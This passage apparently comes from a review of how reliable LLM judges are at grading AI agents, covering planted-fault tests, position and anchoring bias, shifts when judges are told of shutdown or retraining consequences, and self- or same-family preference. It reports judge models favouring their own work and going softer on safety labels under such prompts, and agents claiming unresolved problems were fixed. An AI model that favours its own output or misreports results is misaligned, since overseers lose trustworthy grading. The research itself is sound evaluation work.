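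Programs and AI judges can both grade well if their developers test them thoroughly. *Back to Basics* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, tested its graders on 549 cases that included near misses. The programs were right 98.9% of the time and the judge 98.2%. A program that has passed tests like these is a reasonable standard for evaluating a judge. If the program hasn't been tested this way, a person should look at the runs where it and the judge disagree before counting them as the judge's mistakes.

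## Experiments that alter what the judge is shown

When a judge disagrees with a program or a person, someone has to work out which one is wrong. Researchers can avoid this by changing one thing themselves, either in the work or in the judge's prompt, and having the judge grade the work with and without the change.

Some changes should alter the verdict. If a researcher takes the record of an agent handling a refund correctly and edits it so that the agent skips a required check, a good judge passes the original and fails the edited copy. Other changes shouldn't alter the verdict, such as swapping the order of two replies. If the judge prefers a different reply after the swap, one of its verdicts must be wrong, and the researcher can tell this without knowing which reply is better.

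### Planted faults

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested judges on a simulated support desk much like the online shop in the refund example. A fixed script handles every request correctly by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the refund policy, checking eligibility, refunding the authorised amount or escalating the case, and replying. Mohammadi made each of 300 faulty runs by changing one step of a correct run and replaying it, then added 100 correct runs. All 400 labels are exact because Mohammadi knew what, if anything, had changed in each run.

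Four of the six types of fault leave the agent's reply unchanged. A judge that sees only the customer's request and the reply can't detect these faults, because it receives the same text as it would for the correct run. Yet a judge of this kind, based on Qwen2.5-14B, flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type.

The judge would have flagged the correct versions of those runs just as often. Its flags depended on the kind of request. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 correct runs that ended in an escalation because the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Faults that Mohammadi could plant only in refund runs therefore seemed easiest to catch.

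*Recall*, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, can thus credit a judge with detecting faults it never saw. Mohammadi recommends reporting *paired discrimination*, which compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat y(\tau_i)-\hat y(\tau_i^{0})\right)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is a faulty run, $\tau_i^{0}$ is its correct original, and $\hat y$ is 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 otherwise. A judge scores +1 if it flags every faulty run and no correct ones, and 0 if it flags both kinds equally often, however many runs it flags. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it a recall of 99% but a paired discrimination of about −0.01.

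| Planted fault | Reply changes | Recall, reply only | Δ, reply only | Recall, checking steps | Δ, checking steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Looked up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunded without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunded the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
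| Stopped before finishing | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the model-serving software. The judge's recall on the four invisible types fell to 20–26%, and its paired discrimination on them was still zero.

### Checking each step

The last two columns of the table show the results when the same model was given the full trajectory and told to check each step. It caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. With only 100 correct runs, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, about 40% of the judge's flags would be false alarms.

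The judge was weak at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi inserted four different invented promises into replies. The judge caught one of them, a voucher offered as an apology, all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, but the record showed no cancellation. The judge went through all six steps and approved the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

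The step-checking judge had both more evidence and a different instruction, so Mohammadi tested the two separately. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its paired discrimination was +0.69 on the faults that left the reply unchanged. It still caught every refund that was for the wrong amount or was issued without the eligibility check, but it caught only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice. The judge had to see the steps to catch any of these faults, and it also had to be told to check them to catch the less obvious ones.

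Real faults may not resemble planted ones. Mohammadi had an agent based on the same Qwen model handle 60 requests, and a program with eight rules found 13 failures, all cases where the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. The planted early stops always ended with a promise to get back to the customer. In the 7 real ones the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that read as if the problem had been resolved. Tests with planted faults can't show how often agents make each mistake, and these results suggest that they can also overestimate how well a judge catches real ones.

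The eight-rule program caught every planted fault of four types and raised no false alarms on correct runs, but it missed all the invented promises and all the repeated order lookups. Mohammadi then wrote a ninth rule that required the tool calls to follow the script's order exactly. This caught the repeated lookups, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 real runs that the other rules had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated a case more than once. The step-checking judge flagged only 4 of those 47, so a judge may be the better grader in this case.

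### RAND's test generator

Planting faults by hand takes time. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from RAND that generates such tests for any judge. For agents, one model plans a series of edits to a transcript and another makes them, so that the agent either breaks or satisfies the rubric. A person can then accept, correct or reject the result. Dev and colleagues cite recent studies in which a simple judge with a rubric did at least as well as more complex methods, and argue that evaluators need more reliable judges rather than more complex ones.

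They tried the tool on transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful requests:

| Judge | Missed violations, of 16 | Wrongly flagged transcripts, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.5 seems too lenient and Gemini 2.5 Pro too strict, but 16 transcripts are too few to be sure. The 95% interval for Opus's miss rate runs from about 11% to 59%, and GPT-4o's from about 2% to 38%. People also had to correct the tool's work on 14 of the 16 transcripts with planted violations, mainly because the safety guardrails of GPT-4o, the editing model, interfered with the edits.

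The tool can also make changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding blank lines or paraphrasing. Dev and colleagues tested such changes on three benchmarks that don't involve agents and concluded that formatting changes generally disrupted judges more than paraphrasing did. However, formatting may not explain the low scores on student essays. The four judges averaged between 35% and 52.5% on the three formatting tests for these essays, but they averaged only 37.5% on exact copies.

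### Swapping the order

To test for position bias, a researcher has the judge compare the same two pieces of work twice, once in each order. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, call it a *position flip* when the judge prefers a different answer after the swap. If $c_{AB}$ is the answer it chooses when A comes first and $c_{BA}$ the one it chooses when B comes first, the flip rate over $N$ pairs is

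$$\text{PFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left[c_{AB}^{(i)}\ne c_{BA}^{(i)}\right]$$

Suppose agent A refunded the right card and agent B refunded a gift card. A judge that must pick one can respond in four ways:

| Choice when A comes first | Choice when B comes first | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Stable preference for A |
| B | B | Stable preference for B, which is wrong |
| A | B | Flip: the judge chose the first run both times |
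| B | A | Flip: the judge chose the second run both times |

A judge could also change its choice at random, so a swap test needs a control. Shaik and colleagues tested three small Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B with the randomness in their output switched off. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed none of the verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 of them.

They also compared the judges' choices with the correct answers in JudgeBench. On stable pairs, the judges were right 60% to 69% of the time in the original order. On pairs that flipped, exactly one of the two choices is right, so accuracy over both orders is always 50%. A flip shows that a verdict is unreliable, but these judges also got more than 30% of the stable pairs wrong.

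Larger models also change their verdicts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of comparisons between first drafts, so the researchers had the models revise each summary to about a tenth of its article's length. The longer summary then won 57% of comparisons.

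When length was controlled and ties weren't allowed, the judges flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. GPT-OSS-120b had the lowest rate and DeepSeek-V3.1 the highest, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini in between. The summaries were very similar, so the rates might be lower if the judges were comparing two agents and only one had issued the refund.

The position that judges favoured depended on where the article appeared in the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary both times on 52% of pairs and the second both times on 1%. When the article came after them, it chose the second both times on 26% and the first both times on 7%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article. A team that measures position bias with one prompt can't assume that the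 result holds for another.

Some flips are due to chance rather than the order. When Zarei and colleagues repeated identical prompts, GPT-OSS-120b changed about 15% of its choices. A judge with that much randomness and no position bias would also flip on about 15% of pairs, so chance may explain more than half of this judge's flips. GPT-5-mini changed about 13% of its choices between identical prompts but flipped on 42% to 46% of the same pairs when the order was swapped, so order had a large effect on its choices.

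### What swapping and ties repair

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, use a statistical model to separate a judge's preference for an answer from its preference for a position. Let $\theta$ be the strength of its preference for answer A and $\beta$ the strength of its preference for whichever answer comes first. The logarithm of the odds that it chooses A over B is then

$$\ell_{AB}=2\theta+2\beta \quad\text{when A comes first,}\qquad \ell_{BA}=2\theta-2\beta \quad\text{when B comes first.}$$

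If the judge sees the answers in only one order, a high value could come from a good answer or a good position. Showing both orders separates the effect of the answer, $\theta=(\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BA})/4$, from the effect of position, $\beta=(\ell_{AB}-\ell_{BA})/4$, assuming that position has the same effect on every pair.

The researchers estimated $\beta$ for three judges that compared summaries of news articles. The last column, worked out from the model, shows how often each judge would choose the second of two equally good summaries if it didn't declare a tie:

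| Judge | Estimated β | Chooses the second of two equal summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 99% |

Judges differ a lot, as they did in Norman and colleagues' tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary both times on 794 pairs and the first both times on one pair.

If a team shows the judge each pair of runs in both orders and averages the results, neither agent gains an advantage from its position. But averaging doesn't reveal which run the judge would have chosen without the bias. A judge that always chooses the second run gives each agent one win per pair, so even a much better agent ends up with a win rate of 50%.

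Allowing ties gives the judge an alternative to guessing. It also preserves information, because forced choices can split 50–50 either when the answers are equally good or when the graders strongly disagree. But the judge can then be inconsistent in a new way, by declaring a tie in only one of the two orders. Zarei and colleagues found that adding a tie option to a plain comparison prompt made verdicts less consistent overall in six of eight settings. With the article first, GPT-5-mini reversed its choice less often, but its total rate of inconsistent pairs rose from 27% to 39%. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, yet the rate at which it reversed its choice in the same layout rose from 53% to 70%.

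Allowing ties worked better with a more careful procedure. Zarei and colleagues had judges write an assessment of each summary on four criteria before comparing the summaries on each criterion. When judges wrote these assessments and could declare ties, inconsistency was 44% to 65% lower than in criterion-by-criterion comparisons with neither. However, they picked a winner less often. They named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and declared a tie both times in 51% to 67%. The study had no human labels, so it is unknown how many of those ties were justified.

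### Order effects with only one run

Position bias could affect a judge even when it grades each run separately, because the rubric still lists the possible scores in some order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* with six open-weight judges, which are models anyone can download. For a five-point scale, they used ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time.

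When grading summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 28% of the time and the last 17%, while Gemma-3-27B chose the first 12% of the time and the last 31%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Shorter scales don't necessarily reduce this position bias, which for most judges was strongest with two or nine options. That is a concern for agent grading, since many rubrics have only two options, pass and fail.

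The order of the criteria also affected the scores when one prompt asked for several. Grading each criterion in a separate call would avoid this, but costs more. These shifts can change decisions. When Xu and colleagues ranked several responses to the same prompt, reordering the rubric's options changed which response came top on 15% to 41% of prompts.

Averaging over several orders reduces the effect, and random orders work about as well as a balanced set. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. Averaging improved agreement with human scores mainly for judges with a strong bias. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with human scores was about 0.08 higher with ten different orders than with ten repeats of the same order.

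### Earlier scores

When an agent's work fails a gate, the agent often tries again, and the judge's prompt may still contain the earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a score affects the new one. In psychology, anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one.

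The researchers had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, they gave the models only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, they also told the models that the text was a revision, and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. They picked the earlier scores at random from below the pass mark, so these carried no information about the texts. The table shows how the added details changed the grades. *Cohen's d* is the change in the mean divided by the typical spread of scores.

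| Judge | Change in mean score | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

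The change in mean score was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The two largest changes came from capable commercial models, so choosing a stronger judge doesn't solve the problem. The average change was much smaller for code reviews (−0.05) than for summaries, creative writing and factual answers (−0.28 to −0.34).

Anchoring may explain only part of the effect. GPT-4.1 scored one creative text lower when it saw an earlier score, but whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. On one summary, higher earlier scores did lead to higher new ones. The judges may have reacted partly to learning that someone had already rejected the text, which would be reasonable because a real earlier score contains some information. But a shop that wants an independent check of a second refund attempt shouldn't show the judge the first result.

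The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. An older classifier had put 222 of them in the wrong category. Showing GPT-4.1 the old label reduced the share of these errors it corrected from 21.6% to 11.3%. On the other 219 messages, showing it a wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

Warning the judge to ignore earlier results stopped wrong labels from reducing GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 messages. But when Kapetanovic and colleagues tried a similar warning on one summary, the score still dropped by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is simpler and avoids the problem.

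These figures describe what happens when a judge sees a low earlier score. They don't show how many systems in use give judges such scores, and the study didn't test high ones. An earlier passing score could plausibly make a judge more lenient, which would be worse when the judge decides whether work is accepted.

### Stated consequences

A prompt may also describe what will happen as a result of the judge's verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) label 1,520 AI responses as safe or unsafe. The responses ranged from harmless to openly dangerous. Each judge labelled them under a neutral prompt and under three prompts that described a consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be shut down, or high-scoring models would be released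 to millions of users.

The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest change came from DeepSeek-R1 on borderline responses to prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. It labelled 33.1% of those responses unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% under the prompt saying that high scores meant wider deployment. The researchers had expected the second prompt to make judges stricter.

The average effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of responses labelled unsafe fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the prompt. They describe these figures as averages over HarmBench and WildGuard, another safety benchmark, but averaging their detailed results for both gives a fall of 0.3 to 2.6 points.

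They also count 58 of 72 combinations of judge, prompt, benchmark and type of response as lenient, including those with no change. In the detailed results, 46 combinations became more lenient, 10 stayed the same and 16 became stricter. On WildGuard, DeepSeek-R1 became slightly stricter on all four types of response under the deployment prompt.

More lenient verdicts were sometimes more accurate. Under each consequence prompt, Qwen wrongly labelled 7.3% of the clearly safe HarmBench responses unsafe, down from 10%. But under the shutdown and deployment prompts, it also caught fewer of the dangerous responses, 92% instead of 96%.

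The cause is uncertain because the study had no prompt with an extra sentence about something irrelevant. All three consequence prompts described the grading as part of a safety programme, an audit or a deployment decision, and that alone might affect a judge. Comparing them with a prompt containing an equally long sentence on an irrelevant topic, such as the report's format, would show whether the consequences matter.

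The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that inspecting a judge's reasoning won't reveal this bias. But their search terms included "consequence" and "production", ordinary words that should turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful content, so the search may have missed some of the text.

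These experiments don't show how often the prompts given to judges in actual use include a sentence about what happens to the agent afterwards. A team can check its own judge's prompt for such a sentence and easily delete it.

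## Experiments on whether judges favour their own work

Developers often use the same model as both agent and judge, or use two models from one company. In Im's customer-service study, a GPT-4.1-mini judge passed nearly all the failed runs by agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. The judge may have been lenient towards any agent, or especially lenient towards these two. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output more favourably than the output deserves. It is hard to measure because a judge's high rating of its own work may be deserved.

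Suppose models A and B each handle the same 100 refund requests, and an expert decides which of them did better on each request. Both models then judge all 100 pairs:

| Judge | Own wins, according to the expert | Own wins, according to the judge | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 45 | 15 |

B's excess is three times as large as A's, although A has the higher raw own-win rate. But even the excess doesn't prove favouritism. Suppose B recognised all 30 of its real wins and also chose its own work in 15 of the 70 cases it lost. It may have favoured that work, or it may have missed flaws that it would also have missed in anyone else's.

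### Subtracting a gold judgment

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measure the excess. Their DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is a judge's own-win rate minus the win rate that gold judgments give the same answers. In their model of the judge,

$$\text{DBG}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\delta+b_A)-\sigma(\delta)\right]$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference in quality between the two answers to instruction $x$, $b_A$ is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and $\sigma$ converts a difference into a probability of winning. In the refund example, the DBG score is 5 points for A and 15 for B.

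The gold judgments came from three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues used 500 tasks from each of three datasets and showed the judges every pair of answers in both orders. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time. The gold judges chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own work.

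Small models had much higher DBG scores than large ones. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B had 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased and recommend them as judges. But a judge that flipped a coin would choose its own answer half the time, so if its answers deserved to win only 8% of the time, it would have a DBG score of 42 points without favouring itself.

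The gold judgments are also uncertain. On 100 pairs of answers, they gave one model a win rate of 66%, close to the 63% that people gave it, but they agreed with people on only 74 of the pairs. If the three gold judges all favour some style of answer, the score doesn't distinguish that preference from quality.

### Comparing a judge's mistakes about itself and others

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test whether a judge would make the same mistake about another model's answer. They take questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a reference answer, and find another model whose answer also lost to that reference. Then they compare

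$$\Delta=P_J(\text{own}\succ\text{reference})-P_J(\text{other}\succ\text{reference})$$

$P_J$ is the probability that judge $J$ prefers an inferior answer over the reference. The first term covers the judge's own answers, and the second covers the other model's. In the refund example, B chose its own losing work about 21% of the time. If it chose a third model's losing work just as often, $\Delta$ would average zero.

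Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to 37,448 comparisons, using the designs of four earlier papers. For AlpacaEval they reused the data that Chen and colleagues had released, and the pattern by model size reversed:

| Judge | Preferred its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
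| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model did no better than chance, regardless of who wrote the worse answer. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favoured their own work.

Across all the experiments, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated a well-known 2024 experiment in which Panickssery and colleagues used news summaries to link self-preference to models' ability to recognise their own text. In their repeat, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than it chose other models' inferior summaries.

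A large effect remained in some experiments, but the average obscures this because the control removed more than 100% of the effect in many others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B still preferred its own wrong answers by 23.3 points, although this result comes from only 58 questions. The control is also imperfect because two answers can both lose to the reference and still differ in quality.

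When a judge decides whether work is accepted and it passes its own failed refund, the damage is the same whether it couldn't detect the mistake or favoured itself. The cause matters more when the judge ranks agents, because equal error rates across agents don't change their order.

Some judges are biased against their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two models outside the group had scored as roughly equal in quality. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer in pairs written by other models. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline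 of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%.

This baseline adjusts for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers, but not for judges whose scores depend on style. A judge that writes long answers and scores long answers higher would still appear to favour itself.

### Work without a writing style, and false labels

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the work being judged. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

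Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. To separate these effects, Chae and colleagues fitted

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\beta_S\cdot\text{is\_self}+u_{\text{judge}}+u_{\text{selector}}+u_{\text{selection}}$$

where the $u$ terms absorb how severe the judge is, how good a model's selections usually are, and how good this particular selection is. The remaining self-preference, $\beta_S$, was 0.181 points with all ten judges. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers dropped two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two neighbouring scores.

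So the statistical controls alone didn't bring the effect to zero. In another analysis, Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the effect vary by judge. The average effect was then not statistically significant, but the judges differed widely, much as judges did in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

The researchers next told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. For each judge, they matched 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had scored about equally. The judge then scored every selection six times, three times labelled "your own selection" and three times labelled as another language model's. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points, while the true author made a difference of only 0.02.

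All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals and a ten-point scale. The label raised overall scores by 0.196 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.116. A prompt that asks a model to review "your own work" could have a similar effect, and a team can usually leave those words out.

### Ranks from outside judges in medicine

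Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found self-preference in every judge they tested. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The main measure compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the average rank the other judges give that same answer:

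$$D_{jq}=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k\neq j}r_{kqj}-r_{jqj}$$

Here $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives model $j$'s answer to question $q$, and $J$ is the number of judges. The researchers also adjusted the ranks for the order in which the answers appeared. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, with a 95% interval of 1.18 to 1.26. Four of the eight judges show how this measure differs from the raw own-win rate:

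| Judge | Positions gained by own answer | Own-win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest own-win rate, but the other judges also ranked its answers near the top. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7. A judge ranking at random would have given its own answers an average rank of 4.5, so random ranking can't explain the gap.

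Revealing the models' names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.094 positions, whereas Chae and colleagues' labels clearly increased the judge's preference for its own work. A possible reason is that their labels identified the judge's own work directly, while a model may not connect a product name with itself.

The other difference, which is harder to settle, is that Chae and colleagues' judges saw only lists of ingredients, while the medical judges read full answers. A judge may prefer the content and formatting it tends to produce, without recognising the answer as its own. Roytburg and colleagues' control would also detect this preference, and some of it did remain on open-ended tasks. But Ansari and colleagues had no gold labels to show which answers were inferior, and their physician review was still incomplete, so in some cases the judge may have been right about its own answer and the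 other judges wrong.

### Model families

A judge might also favour other models from the same developer. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own developer's models an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other developers did, but that average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested families without having any model judge its own answers. They used four families of open-weight models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. A judge from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. They describe the average support that judge family $j$ gives candidate family $c$ as

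$$P(j,c)=\mu+a_j+b_c+\gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the candidate's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ is this judge's particular preference for it. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gives $\frac{4}{3}(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$ for family $f$, which mixes strength with preference. Comparing different judges' support for the same family gives $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, and the strength drops out.

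The measured bias depends heavily on which comparison is used. By the first, Qwen had a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi had none, and across the four families this measure correlated at 0.95 with the quality of their answers. The second compares the support a judge gave its own family's answers with the support other judges gave those same answers. These figures were 0.620 and 0.544 for Qwen, and 0.497 and 0.421 for Yi, so both families got the same lift of 7.6 points. The lift was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma.

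The judges' preference for their own work didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues accounted for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs. It shrank by 61% when they accounted for how predictable each judge found the text, which fits the idea that judges like familiar writing. But this correlation doesn't show that familiarity causes the preference, because good answers may also be more predictable.

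### A judge from another company

These results support the common remedy of using a judge from a different company than the agent's. But if a shop is choosing between agents from two companies, a judge from either company may favour that company's agent. The judge should come from a third company, or the panel should be balanced. In Awuni and colleagues' data, a panel with one judge from the same model family as one of the candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel on 18.5% of comparisons.

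An unrelated judge can still make the same mistakes as a related one. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel provides about as much independent information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

separate judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per item. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of the items.

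Choosing judges from different model families hardly helped. Judges' errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and a panel with only one judge per family was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. Some of this correlation could reflect debatable labels, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

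Model family made more difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops. The errors of its 21 judge configurations had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Together, the configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, though the panel still beat each of its members.

The most capable judges may share the most errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Wrong gold labels may account for part of this correlation. When judges are this accurate, a few mislabelled pairs make up a sizeable share of their apparent errors, and good judges will all be marked wrong on those pairs.

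Adding weaker judges makes a panel more independent, but not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, which raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for those three.

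### Evidence from agent runs

Most of these experiments use short written answers. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) likewise notes that earlier work on self-preference measured verdicts on fixed pairs of responses. An agent's record also contains database results and error messages that no model wrote, so a judge's preference for familiar writing may matter less. But long records are harder to grade, and an uncertain judge may rely more on style.

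Ansari and colleagues went partway towards testing longer work by simulating consultations, though these involved no tools. Judges ranked their own side of 200 conversations 0.53 to 0.62 positions higher than outsiders did, and this gap showed no clear change between two and eight turns.

Some studies of agents can't separate the quality of the work from the judge's bias. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 grade seven agents on handling customer complaints. GPT-5 scored DeepSeek-V4-Pro slightly above itself overall. It may still have favoured its own work, since there was no gold label to show whether DeepSeek's lead should have been larger.

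In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had four judges score 25 agent configurations on tau2-bench's customer-service tasks. They estimated that sharing a model family with the judge raised an agent's score by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. The judges' overall rankings still matched the benchmark's own closely, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were within ten percentage points of each other, the main judge preferred the worse agent 31% of the time. That figure includes every kind of error, though a 0.75-point advantage could plausibly decide a close comparison.

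How the work is presented to the judge may also matter. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judged coding and tool-use actions more leniently when the actions appeared as their own earlier turns in the conversation. Merely telling a model in the prompt that it was the author did not have this effect.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) has the clearest comparison, because a program also scored the same tool calls. On average, GPT-5.4 scored its own calls 0.012 above the program, which is within the range of −0.024 to +0.034 for its scores of four other models' calls. The exception was the accuracy of the sequence of calls, where GPT-5.4 scored itself 0.172 above the program and no other model more than 0.008 above it. GPT-5.4 may have favoured its own way of ordering the steps, or the program may have rejected some valid orders that GPT-5.4 tends to use.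 Someone would have to read those runs to tell which.

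## Repeated scoring and changes of judge version

A shop that tests its refund judge in February may be using a different version by September. Guo notes in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI peer review, that Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between those months of 2026. The same version may also give a different verdict when it grades the same run again. Exam boards have studied both problems in human raters for decades.

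### Human raters over time

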